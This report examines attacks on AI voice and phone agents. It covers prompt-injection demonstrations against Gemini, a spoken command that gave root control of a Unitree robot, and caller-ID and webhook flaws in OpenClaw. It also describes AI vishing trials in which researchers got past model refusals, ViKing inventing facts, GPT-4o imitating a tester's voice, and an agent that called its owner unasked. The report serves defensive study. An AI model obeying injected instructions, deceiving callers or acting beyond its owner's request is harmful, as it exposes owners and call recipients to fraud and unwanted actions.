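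The second Zoom demonstration also depended on a special set-up. After the first study, Google had begun checking links against its Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites. Yair got round this by using a web address that was rated safe but redirected the phone to Zoom. The address belonged to SafeBreach, whose public website never redirected anyone. The redirect came from a local server that Yair had configured the test phone to use. A real attacker would need a website with a safe rating, which SafeBreach thinks is easy to get because ordinary sites receive one automatically after a while.

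### A humanoid robot and a spoken sentence

Reports from late 2025 describe a voice attack that could have more alarming physical effects. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* summarises demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, in which attackers took over robots by voice or wireless link and spread the attack to other robots. This second-hand brief is weak evidence for what happened on stage.

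A better source describes a similar attack, shown that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. In the talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu and two other researchers from the security company DARKNAVY describe taking over a humanoid robot made by Unitree. One spoken or typed sentence was enough to make the robot's language model run commands on its computer as root, the account with unlimited privileges. According to Heise's news report on the talk, *39C3*, the robot was a Unitree G1, which used a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions.

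This attack goes further than the Gemini attacks, which were confined to functions that Google had connected. It is a clear case of excessive agency, in which an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. A robot has to walk and wave when someone asks, but its language model does not need unlimited control of the operating system to do that. If the model had been limited to a fixed list of movements, the attacker could have done much less with the same sentence.

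Besides the voice attack, the researchers found flaws in the robot's radio link and in Unitree's cloud service. They say they could take complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and loudspeaker, by combining the voice attack with the cloud flaw. Unitree told them it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. Heise's report mentions no response from Unitree about the voice attack.

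The evidence supports the claim that a spoken sentence can give an attacker control of the robot's computer. The most frightening footage separately shows what someone with that much control can make the robot do, and should not be credited to voice control. In Hamburg, the robot punched a test dummy when someone said a codeword, but the team had first modified its firmware, the built-in software that controls its movements. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a similar takeover that Qiao saw first-hand. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at Qiao, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xuangan Xiao told Qiao that the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. The article does not mention a spoken command.

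### What researchers can learn from their own accounts

A demonstration on the researchers' own account and devices can show that all the steps of an attack work together in a real product, which a test with simulated tools cannot. Google accepted both reports about Gemini and changed the product in response, which further supports those findings.

An attack has to work only once to be demonstrated, and a video of it doesn't show how many attempts it took. Neither Gemini study gives a success rate for its working attacks. The clearest figure in the follow-up study is for a method that failed in 100% of attempts, but SafeBreach doesn't give the number of attempts.

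Unlike a stranger, the researchers also knew which devices the apartment had, what to call them, and that Gemini had permission to use them. A stranger could send the same invitation to thousands of people at almost no extra cost, but most of them probably wouldn't have connected windows for Gemini to open.

Yair assumed that a user who heard a sentence in Chinese would dismiss it as a glitch and answer the English question. That is plausible, but the post describes no test on people who did not know about the attack. A study of fake confirmations, run like the volunteer test in *Piggybacking on Perception*, could measure how many people say "yes", how many ask what the foreign sentence meant, and how many look at the screen.

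These studies don't measure how often criminals use such attacks. Wen said that nobody had maliciously exploited the flaws in the first study, and The Hacker News reports no evidence of real-world use of those in the second. Google can search its own records, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that criminals haven't exploited these flaws. But a successful attack of the second kind would look as if the owner had consented, so both the owner and an investigator could miss it.

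Incident counts can mix researchers' demonstrations with attacks on the public. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* classifies SafeBreach's findings as an "AI Incident", partly because researchers had exploited the flaw in demonstrations. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

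## Reported flaws in identifying callers, and what caller ID can prove

In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers disclosed that the allowlist in the software's optional phone extension failed to block callers who were not on it. The flaw is listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue as CVE-2026-28446. Callers who got through reached an agent that could answer and run tools. The flaw put owners at risk only if they had enabled the extension and limited incoming calls with an allowlist or a related setting called pairing.

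GCVE's *GHSA-4RJ2-GPMH-QQ5X* (2026), a database copy of the developers' advisory, reports that the software accepted any caller whose number ended with an approved number, instead of requiring an exact match. The software also accepted calls with no caller ID. A likely reason is that programming languages treat all text as ending with empty text, so a test for matching endings can accept a blank number.

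Suppose the owner has approved only the invented number +1 202 555 0143:

| Caller ID presented | Flawed check | Correct check |
|---|---|---|
| +1 202 555 0143 | Accept | Accept |
| None | Accept | Reject |
| +999 1 202 555 0143 | Accept | Reject |
| +1 202 555 0199 | Reject | Reject |

The correct check puts both numbers in the same format and accepts the caller's number c only if

c is not empty, and c = a for some number a on the allowlist.

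Accepting a blank caller ID was the more serious mistake, because many phones let a caller withhold their number and the attacker did not need to know whom the owner had approved. Whether the attack worked depended on how the phone provider reported such calls. The other mistake was harder to exploit because no real phone has the long number in the table. An attacker would have to falsify it, and anyone who can do that could probably present the approved number itself, which even a correct check would accept.

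Public records differ on which versions had the flaw. The CVE entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026), lists versions before 2026.2.1, as does *CVE-2026-28446* from AISLE, the security company whose researchers helped report the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026) has the same wording in its description, but its data lists 2026.2.1 as affected. The developers' advisory uses 2026.2.1 as its example of a vulnerable version and gives 2026.2.2 as the first fixed one. An owner who relied on the CVE description and updated only to 2026.2.1 would therefore still have been vulnerable.

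### Call events without a call

Another flaw, CVE-2026-28465, let an attacker fake the webhooks that notify the agent's software about a call. A webhook arrives over the internet, so the software has to verify that the phone provider sent it. Many servers sit behind a proxy, a machine that receives web requests and passes them on. The proxy can add forwarding headers that record details of the original request, such as the address it was sent to.

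According to GCVE's *GHSA-3M3Q-X3GJ-F79X* (2026), some installations trusted forwarding headers when verifying webhooks, even if the proxy had not written them. An outsider could therefore supply false headers and get a forged event accepted. Version 2026.2.3 of the extension ignores these headers unless the owner has named the proxy as trusted. The developers published no fix under the extension's older package name, so its users had to switch to the new package.

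A forged event could get past even a correct allowlist, because the event includes the caller's number and the attacker could fill in an approved one. If the provider transcribes the caller's speech and sends the text in a webhook, the attacker might also be able to supply words that nobody spoke. But the attacker would have no phone line to hear the answer on, and so would be in much the same position as the sender of a malicious email.

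### Later flaws with similar causes

Researchers kept finding flaws in how OpenClaw identified callers and events. Several, like the blank caller ID flaw, happened because the software treated missing information as permission.

OSV's *CVE-2026-26319* (2026) describes a flaw in verifying webhooks from the phone provider Telnyx. The software accepted unsigned events if the owner had not entered Telnyx's public key, which it needs to verify them. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this and a related problem with Twilio, in which a compatibility setting for ngrok, a service that makes a local server reachable from the internet, switched off the signature check. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) rates the Twilio problem as moderate because it arose only if the owner turned the setting on and exposed the server.

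A closer parallel to a stranger on the phone involved Discord, a chat service with group voice channels. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wpg9-4g4v-f9rc* (2026), the code that handled speech from a channel did not pass on whether the speaker was the owner, and the next piece of code treated the speaker as the owner by default. Another person could therefore reach tools reserved for the owner, including the one for scheduling tasks, but only from the same voice channel as the owner's agent. The remedy in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25497* is to "fail closed", which means treating a speaker of unknown status as a non-owner.

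Other flaws arose because the signature check and the check for repeats used different rules to decide whether two messages were the same. An attacker who has captured a genuine webhook can send it again with its valid signature, so the software also has to remember which webhooks it has already processed. In OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026), the signature check ignored the order of the details in a Plivo webhook's address, but the check for repeats treated a different order as a new message. An attacker could therefore rearrange the details to make an old event look new without invalidating its signature. OSV's *CVE-2026-41351* (2026) describes a similar trick with Telnyx, in which the attacker wrote the same signature in a different encoding. The developers fixed both flaws in versions released at the end of March.

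These flaws show that much of a voice agent's security depends on ordinary software outside the language model. Even a model that refused every manipulative caller would not have protected against a forged event that appeared to come from the owner. The flaws don't show that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors. Its code is public, many people examine it, and its developers publish the flaws they find. A company that runs a closed phone agent could make the same mistakes without outsiders learning of them.

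### How to read a vulnerability record

A vulnerability record shows that an attacker could reach a flaw under stated conditions, but not whether anyone has. For the blank caller ID flaw, the CVE entry gives a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives 9.8. The scores differ only in their rating of how far an attack could disrupt the system, and neither measures how often attacks happen.

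The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which adds its own assessment to such records, listed exploitation of the flaw as "none" on 11 March 2026. That rating should mean there are no known attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. Yet the developers' advisory had included short instructions for reproducing the flaw since February. The entry is still some evidence that nobody had reported an attack, but it understates how easy an attack would have been.

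The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for this flaw was about 0.7% on 13 November, according to GCVE. Such forecasts rely heavily on attacks that sensors detect on computer networks, so a phone call with a withheld number might never enter the data. OpenClaw runs on its owners' equipment and no company holds central logs for it, so each owner would have to look for unfamiliar calls in the phone provider's log.

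Some records contain little analysis. NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-42437*, a later flaw that let attackers disrupt live calls with oversized messages, has a notice saying that NVD is not prioritising the entry for further work, partly for lack of resources. A missing score there does not mean the flaw is minor.

### What the number on the screen proves

Even with every flaw fixed, an allowlist checks only the number that arrives with the call, which may not be the caller's own. Presenting someone else's number is called spoofing. In an internet call, the caller's equipment can supply the number to display, and some phone companies pass it on without checking it. Spoofing can be lawful, as when a business shows its main number for an employee calling from another line, so a network that blocked every mismatch would block some legitimate calls.

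By default, OpenClaw keeps a conversation's memory for each phone number so that repeat callers can pick up where they left off. A stranger who spoofed the owner's number could presumably also continue the owner's conversation and ask the agent what was discussed last time. Owners can avoid this by starting each call with a fresh memory.

The main technical defence against spoofing in the United States is STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which phone companies sign calls. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US communications regulator, explains how it works:

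1. The phone company that puts the call onto the internet-based network creates a signed token. It contains the calling number, the company's identity and an attestation level of A, B or C.
2. The token travels with the call.
3. The receiving company uses a public key to check the signature, and can then use the level when deciding whether to block or label the call.

The level indicates how much the signing company claims to know:

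| Level | Company originated the call | Knows its customer | Verified the customer's right to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not, as with calls from abroad | No | No |

Only level A attests to a customer's right to use the number. It does not identify who is holding the phone, so a thief's call from the owner's unlocked phone can correctly receive level A.

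### Missing signatures and wrong ones

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call can lose its token if any part of its route uses older equipment. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* that 28.2% of calls arrived with level A, 3.9% with B and 8.9% with C. The other 59% had no signature. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over older networks to hide their part in them.

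Whether a call is signed depends heavily on the phone company. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for phone companies, found signatures on about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers and their peers, but on only about 20% for smaller carriers. A private assistant that accepted only level A calls might seldom inconvenience an owner with a large carrier but might block most calls from an owner with a small one.

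Wrong attestations are a more serious problem, because they make a false number look verified. The FCC cites several figures, some more useful than others. One is that 48% of illegal calls carry level A, but a fraudster can break the law while calling from a number they really rent, and level A would then be correct. A more relevant figure comes from the American Bankers Association, which examined only spoofed calls. Of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, more than half had level A or B. Not all of those attestations were wrong, because level B does not vouch for the number.

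The clearest figures are for calls from invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. According to data TNS gave the regulator, certain top carriers marked about 8% of these calls as level A in the first half of 2025, while smaller carriers marked 57%. An attacker who wants to spoof an owner's number with a convincing signature therefore has good reason to look for a careless small provider.

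Flaws in identifying callers arise partly because the technical standard leaves each phone company to decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. Companies also often lack the information to judge whether a caller has that right. A customer may get a number from one company and place calls through another, or buy service from a reseller whose customers the signing company does not know. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules on how companies establish a caller's right to use a number.

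Enforcement has also been weak. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body that governs the system, told the FCC that it had never on its own initiative permanently removed a company's permission to sign calls, except for failing to pay fees or supply revenue data. However, STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) describes the removal and addition of many providers in 2025 following FCC orders.

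A signature is probably more useful after an attack than during one, because it identifies the company that signed the call and gives investigators somewhere to start. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* makes this case, even though many of the suspected illegal calls traced that year had untrustworthy signatures. An agent that can unlock a door can reasonably refuse a call with a missing or low attestation, but level A attestation is not enough to give the caller the owner's permissions.

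### PINs and call-backs

A PIN tests something the caller knows, which a spoofed number does not supply. How much protection it gives depends on how the software counts wrong guesses. If the PIN has d random digits and an attacker makes n calls with k different guesses in each, the chance of finding it is

k × n / 10ᵈ

With three guesses per call, the attacker would have a 1.5% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN in 50 calls. A six-digit PIN would reduce that to 0.015%. If the software locked the line after three wrong guesses across all calls, the chance for a four-digit PIN would be 0.03%. But a stranger could then lock the owner out on purpose, so the owner would need another way to reopen the line.

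These figures assume that ordinary software compares the digits. In the Aegis tests of simulated phone agents, callers bypassed the identity check in up to 18.0% of attempts when the model could read the records, but never when separate software checked the answer. Entering a PIN on the keypad is also better than saying it aloud, because people nearby could overhear it and it could end up in a transcript. Neither method protects against a fraudster who phones the owner, pretends to be the assistant and asks for the PIN.

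With a call-back, the agent hangs up and dials the owner's number. Spoofing changes the number that a call displays, but it does not redirect calls made to that number. If a stranger had pretended to be the owner, the real owner's phone would ring, alerting them to the attempt. The software has to take the number from stored settings, never from the conversation, or a caller could ask the agent to ring a different number.

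Call-backs have weaknesses. An attacker might persuade a phone company to move the owner's number to a new SIM card, or set up call forwarding on the owner's account. Someone else in the house might pick up. A nuisance caller could make the agent ring the owner all night unless the software limited the number of call-backs. Still, taking over a phone number is much harder than making it appear on caller ID, so a call-back is a better check than the allowlist alone.

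### Approval in an app

A PIN or call-back verifies the caller for a whole conversation, whereas approval in an app can cover a single action. The owner's phone might show "Unlock the front door?" with the time of the request, and the door would stay locked until the owner unlocked the phone and agreed. This second-channel confirmation would work even if the caller had spoofed the number, guessed the PIN and persuaded the model to open the door.

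As with the fake confirmations on Gemini, approval in the app means little unless ordinary software writes the question from the details of the tool call. People may also approve requests out of habit if the app asks too often, and a driver using a voice agent should not be looking at a screen. App approval therefore works better for a few serious actions, such as unlocking doors, than for every request.

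### Voiceprints and cloned voices

A voiceprint is a numerical description of how someone speaks. The software compares the caller's voice with a stored sample and accepts the caller if the similarity s reaches a threshold t:

accept if s ≥ t

A higher threshold for matching a voice keeps out more impostors, but it also rejects the owner more often, such as on a noisy line or when the owner has a cold. A product's advertised error rate may describe how often it mistakes a random stranger for the owner. That rate is a poor guide to how often cloned speech would pass, because cloning software is designed to produce the similarity that the check measures. An attacker may need only a short recording, perhaps from a video or a voicemail greeting.

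Asking the caller to repeat random words defeats an old recording, but not software that can speak any sentence in the owner's voice. Developers can add a detector for synthetic speech, though *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* showed in 2021 that attackers could fool such detectors even over a phone network. Both cloning and detectors have improved since then, so that result does not show how often such attacks would succeed today. The Aegis and VAmoS tests of phone agents don't show this either, because their agents asked for account details and did not compare voices.

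A voiceprint could be useful for convenience, such as choosing whose calendar to read, or as one reason to refuse a call. It would be risky as the only check before making a payment or unlocking a door. Adding a matching caller ID doesn't make it safe, because an attacker can fake both. The FCC found that a company called Lingo Telecom had given level A attestations, the highest level, to 3,978 robocalls that used a false number and played an AI-generated imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. Those calls were aimed at people, not at voice agents.

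## Trials of agents that call people, and the rules for such calls

An agent that can place calls can also harm the person who answers. Its owner may use it for fraud, or an honest owner's agent may say something untrue or follow a stranger's instructions. Researchers have mostly studied fraud.

### A bot that asks for secrets

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, September 2024) described ViKing, a system that phones people and tries to talk them into revealing confidential information. It combined commercial services: Twilio for the calls, Google for speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the language model and ElevenLabs for the voice.

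The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant received a sheet of public and confidential information and took three calls in random order, without knowing that the callers were bots. Two callers asked for something harmless, such as a delivery address. The other asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number or the secretary's password.

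Four groups of 60 people received warnings that grew stronger from one group to the next. The table shows how many people in each group revealed the information, calculated from the researchers' counts of failed attacks.

| Instructions to the secretary | Direct number | Social security number | Password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
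| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what to withhold | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Scammers have phoned this company before, and staff must protect its information | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) revealed the information. Of the 116 who did not, 48 put the bot off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, and it gave up. Like a call-back, these responses moved the request to a route the bot did not control.

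These rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a real office. The secretary's job was to help callers, and the secrets were fictional, so revealing them had no consequences for the participants. The trial also had no human callers for comparison.

The calls cost $0.59 each on average, but the scam calls were shorter and cost about $0.39. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives a cost per successful attack of about $0.50 for the group with no warning and $1.16 for the group with the strongest warning. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that the higher cost could deter attackers, but it is still low for a working password.

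### A bot that moves the money

A month later, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could carry out the actions a scam requires, but not whether it could persuade a victim. A researcher played a gullible victim who gave the agent, built on GPT-4o, whatever details it wanted, and the agent had to use them in a web browser during the call. The websites were real, and the researchers checked that money had moved.

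They tried each task five times. Actions, time and cost are for successful attempts only.

| Task | Success rate | Actions | Call time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the victim's Gmail account | 60% | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Log in to the victim's Instagram account | 40% | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transfer cryptocurrency | 40% | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Transfer money from a Bank of America account | 20% | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
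| Pose as the tax authority and take a gift card | 20% | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

The agent succeeded in nine of 25 attempts. It attempted each task only five times, so the success rate for each task is very uncertain. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. Still, the agent completed one bank transfer, which shows that such a transfer is possible. In that call, it obtained the victim's one-time login code and retried several steps that had failed.

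Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and others from the bank's complicated website. ViKing also had trouble with spelled-out words, because it treated a pause between letters as the end of the answer. These faults gave people some accidental protection in 2024, but better speech recognition would remove it.

The language models' refusals protected people even less. ViKing's model refused direct requests to deceive people, and GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle passwords, but the researchers in both studies got past these refusals by changing the instructions.

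Neither study followed a whole scam against someone who wasn't expecting it. Multiplying ViKing's 52% by Fang and colleagues' 36% would not show how often such a scam succeeds, because the two rates come from different tasks and one of them assumes a victim who never hesitates.

### What researchers have measured since

The largest later study is *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026). It asked 4,100 US adults what they would do after each had heard one recording or read one transcript. The callers were six AI voice models and humans. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure.

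The caller's story made a large difference to compliance. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the most effective call imitated the voice of a sister in trouble and got a "yes" or "unsure" from 36.1% of listeners. Generic calls about a credit card or email account did much worse. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not listeners thought the voice was human.

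These figures measure what people expect they would do after hearing a recording. In a live call, the caller could answer doubts and apply pressure, but the person called could ask awkward questions or hang up. Counting "unsure" answers as compliance raises the rate.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human scammer paid US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six voice models would make $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, recovering about $16,000 in development costs would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calling. This estimate seems to assume one call at a time. A fraudster running 100 calls at once could break even in two to seven days if the profit per call stayed the same. The comparison with US wages also overstates the models' advantage, because scam call centres tend to operate from poorer countries, as Figueiredo and colleagues point out.

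There is less evidence from calls to real people, and some of it suggests that AI callers are less persuasive than humans. AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* summarises a working paper on overdue consumer loans. The AI callers could explain the debt and answer questions, but they were substantially worse than people at getting borrowers to pay. Borrowers already know about their debt and have reasons to put off paying it, so this result may be weak evidence about calls that fake an emergency.

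Criminals now have ready-made tools for such calls. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports findings from the security company Group-IB about Balonx, a phishing kit with a module that conducts the whole conversation while posing as an invented bank employee called Carolina. Like ViKing, the module relies on commercial AI services. The existence of Balonx doesn't show how often its calls succeed.

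### Whether listeners recognise a synthetic voice

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether 22 people could tell synthetic voices from human ones in 16 short clips from the start of scam calls. Eight clips used synthetic voices, and eight were recordings of people reading the same scripts. On average, listeners identified 37.5% of the clips correctly.

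Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who said "unsure" a quarter of the time and tossed a coin for the rest would average exactly 37.5%. A fairer measure is sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of synthetic clips that a listener labels as AI, F is the share of human clips they label as AI, and z converts each share to a position on a normal distribution. A listener who labels both kinds of clip as AI equally often scores zero. The average score in this study was about zero, so these listeners could not tell the voices apart.

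Listeners often took hesitations, "um" and audible breathing as signs of a real person, although the researchers had put filler words and pauses into all the scripts. They suspected a machine when human speech was clear or monotonous.

The larger study, by Heiding and colleagues, found something similar. Listeners correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time but human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so they seem to have been suspicious of human and AI callers alike.

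A live conversation can give people more clues that a caller is a bot. After learning that the callers were bots, 82% of ViKing's participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges, often because of odd speech or delays. Hindsight may have inflated that figure. But more than half of all participants had revealed the secret, so many must have suspected a machine and helped it anyway. Newer models that listen while they speak can avoid some of the pauses and interruptions that exposed ViKing.

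ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a sales call to a radio host in Brisbane. The caller, who gave the name Daniel, did not disclose at first that it was AI, and the host took several minutes to realise. This is only one account, but it shows why a duty to disclose might matter even when a call is not fraudulent.

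### Speech that departs from instructions

An agent can also say things that its operator did not intend. When ViKing was asked to name the chief executive it claimed to know, it invented a name and a history of meetings. In another call, it introduced itself by the name of the person it was calling. The researchers had told it to be as concise as possible, but its replies averaged more than 15 seconds in about half of the calls. A business making honest calls to its customers could have the same problems.

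An agent's voice can also change. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that in rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one published recording, it exclaimed "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's. This can happen because a model that produces sound directly can generate many voices, and the user's speech is part of the audio it continues from.

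OpenAI trained the model to use only approved preset voices and added a separate classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice as the model speaks. If they don't match, the system stops the output. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests, with a few false alarms.

This safeguard works outside the model, like a permission boundary, but it checks only whose voice is being used. It would have allowed everything ViKing made up, because ViKing spoke in the correct voice.

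### The notice about Retell AI

Retell AI sells a service for building agents that make and answer phone calls. On 24 November 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws with US government funding, issued a notice about the service titled *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*. In it, Kriplani (2025) alleges that Retell's agents have too many permissions and too few safeguards, so that attackers with little skill could run large numbers of scam calls. The notice describes the danger only in general terms, without test results.

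Kriplani advises developers to limit what their agents can do and to require a person's approval for high-risk or high-volume tasks. CERT/CC contacted Retell in August 2025 and Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI in September. The notice includes no statement from any of them.

Retell AI has since added filters for harmful speech and for callers' attempts to manipulate an agent, according to its announcement *Agent Guardrails, Webhook Testing, Auto-Failover, Billing Transparency & more* (10 February 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the CERT/CC notice, so it is unclear whether the filters are a response to it.

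The filters are optional, and customers choose which topics to block, according to Retell AI's *Guardrails*. The system replaces a blocked message with a harmless one while the call continues. The filters could help an honest business when a caller tries to manipulate its agent, but a fraudster would leave them off. Retell also says in *Prevent abuse* that it has many other mechanisms to stop criminals from using its agents.

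Misuse by a paying customer is arguably not a software vulnerability. A stranger who forged call events in OpenClaw gained powers that the owner had not granted, but a fraudster who rents a phone agent and writes a dishonest script already has permission to make calls. The term "excessive agency" also fits badly, since the fraudster needs the agent to make persuasive calls. Kriplani's notice has no CVE number or severity score, which is consistent with this objection. ViKing shows that someone refused by one company could assemble a similar system from general-purpose services.

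The objection seems right about the label, but the company is still responsible. The person who answers the phone cannot change the agent's settings, while the company can vet its customers and see unusual patterns in their calls. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* somewhat supports the practical concern, since the security firm's team won a DEF CON contest for voice bots with one built on Retell.

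Requiring customers to approve their agents' calls won't stop a customer who is a fraudster. It works better when the customer is honest and someone else has manipulated the agent. Retell warns of one such scheme, in which fraudsters use a business's web form to make its agent call foreign numbers and then collect a share of the call charges. Limits on destinations and call volume would also help prevent this.

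### US law: consent before disclosure

The main US law on these calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act, so its robocall rules apply to calls that use them, even if the AI can hold a conversation. Courts hearing private lawsuits may disagree, since the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that they don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

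The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, uses "robocall" for any call made with automatic dialling equipment or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Even a single call to a plumber by a household agent with a synthetic voice therefore appears to qualify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) sets out when callers need consent. Calls to mobile phones require the person's prior consent except in an emergency, and the consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising. Prerecorded advertising calls to home landlines also require written consent, but the rules for other calls to landlines are looser. Businesses have little protection except on their mobile phones.

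An agent could therefore usually ring a restaurant's landline to book a table, but would need consent to ring a plumber's mobile. A plumber who has emailed the agent's owner a mobile number and asked for a call has probably consented to a call about the repair. Consent is harder to show if the agent found the number on a web page.

People can generally withdraw consent in any reasonable way, including during a call, so an agent's software has to record a spoken "don't call me again" and apply it to later calls. The FCC has postponed until January 2027 a requirement that callers treat a refusal of one kind of informational message as a refusal of all such calls and texts from them. The September draft would drop that requirement and let callers specify a single method for withdrawing consent.

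JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains that a message in an artificial voice must also identify whoever is responsible for the call. This identification doesn't tell the listener that the voice is synthetic. A bill before Congress, the Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act, would require callers to disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human.

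The FCC's ruling followed the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and urged Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary, two days before it was held in January 2024. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the AI voice. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had signed the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state charges that included voter suppression.

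In 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without prior consent, including calls with AI-generated voices. Rouzer (2026) opposed the request for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warning of more unwanted calls and imitations of recognisable voices. The public comment period closed in October. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

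Enforcement of these rules is weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who make illegal robocalls rarely pay their fines. The FCC cannot sue to collect them and has to refer cases to the Department of Justice, which pursued collection in only two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Many illegal calls also come from abroad. The law is therefore more likely to restrain a company that regulators can identify and collect fines from than the kind of fraudster who would use Balonx.

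### The EU's duty to disclose AI

Unlike US federal law, EU law directly requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act covers systems that interact directly with people. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people are told this clearly, no later than their first interaction with it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this applies.

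There is an exception if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company would be unwise to rely on this exception for a realistic voice on the phone, given how badly listeners did in the studies above. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

If the same rule had applied in Brisbane, a notice at the start of the call would have saved the radio host several minutes. Such a notice would do less to prevent fraud, because criminals will ignore the rule and many of ViKing's participants helped a caller they say they had recognised as a machine.

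### Who is liable when an agent dials

US law places the duty to obtain consent on "any person making robocalls", in the FCC's words. An AI model is not a legal person, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it. In a 2015 ruling, the FCC said it would consider who took the steps needed to place a call, and whether anyone else was involved enough to count as having initiated it.

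If a business writes the agent's script and uploads a list of numbers, it is fairly clear that the business made the calls. The company supplying the agent could share liability if it helped choose whom to call or what to say. Providing the technology is a weaker basis for liability, although the basis is stronger if the company knows about illegal calls and keeps supplying the service. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

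The owner of a household agent would normally also be the caller, because they gave the agent a phone line and a task. The EU's AI Act instead places the duty to disclose on the provider, and its exemption for open-source software does not cover that duty. An owner who uses an agent only for personal purposes has few obligations under the Act.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a stranger's email makes an agent place a call the owner never wanted, because the call came from the owner's account but the stranger caused it. Either of them could be held responsible under the 2015 test. A court might also ask whether the owner or the developer had ignored an obvious risk, such as letting the agent dial any number it found in an email. The phone provider's log would not be enough to resolve this, so the owner would need a record of what the agent had read before it dialled.

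## Calls and device actions that nobody requested

An agent can make an unwanted call even when no attacker is involved. It might mishear a conversation or treat a vague remark as a request. In early 2026, Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company called Creator Buddy, said his AI agent had acquired a phone number overnight and called him in the morning without being asked.

### The agent that rang its owner

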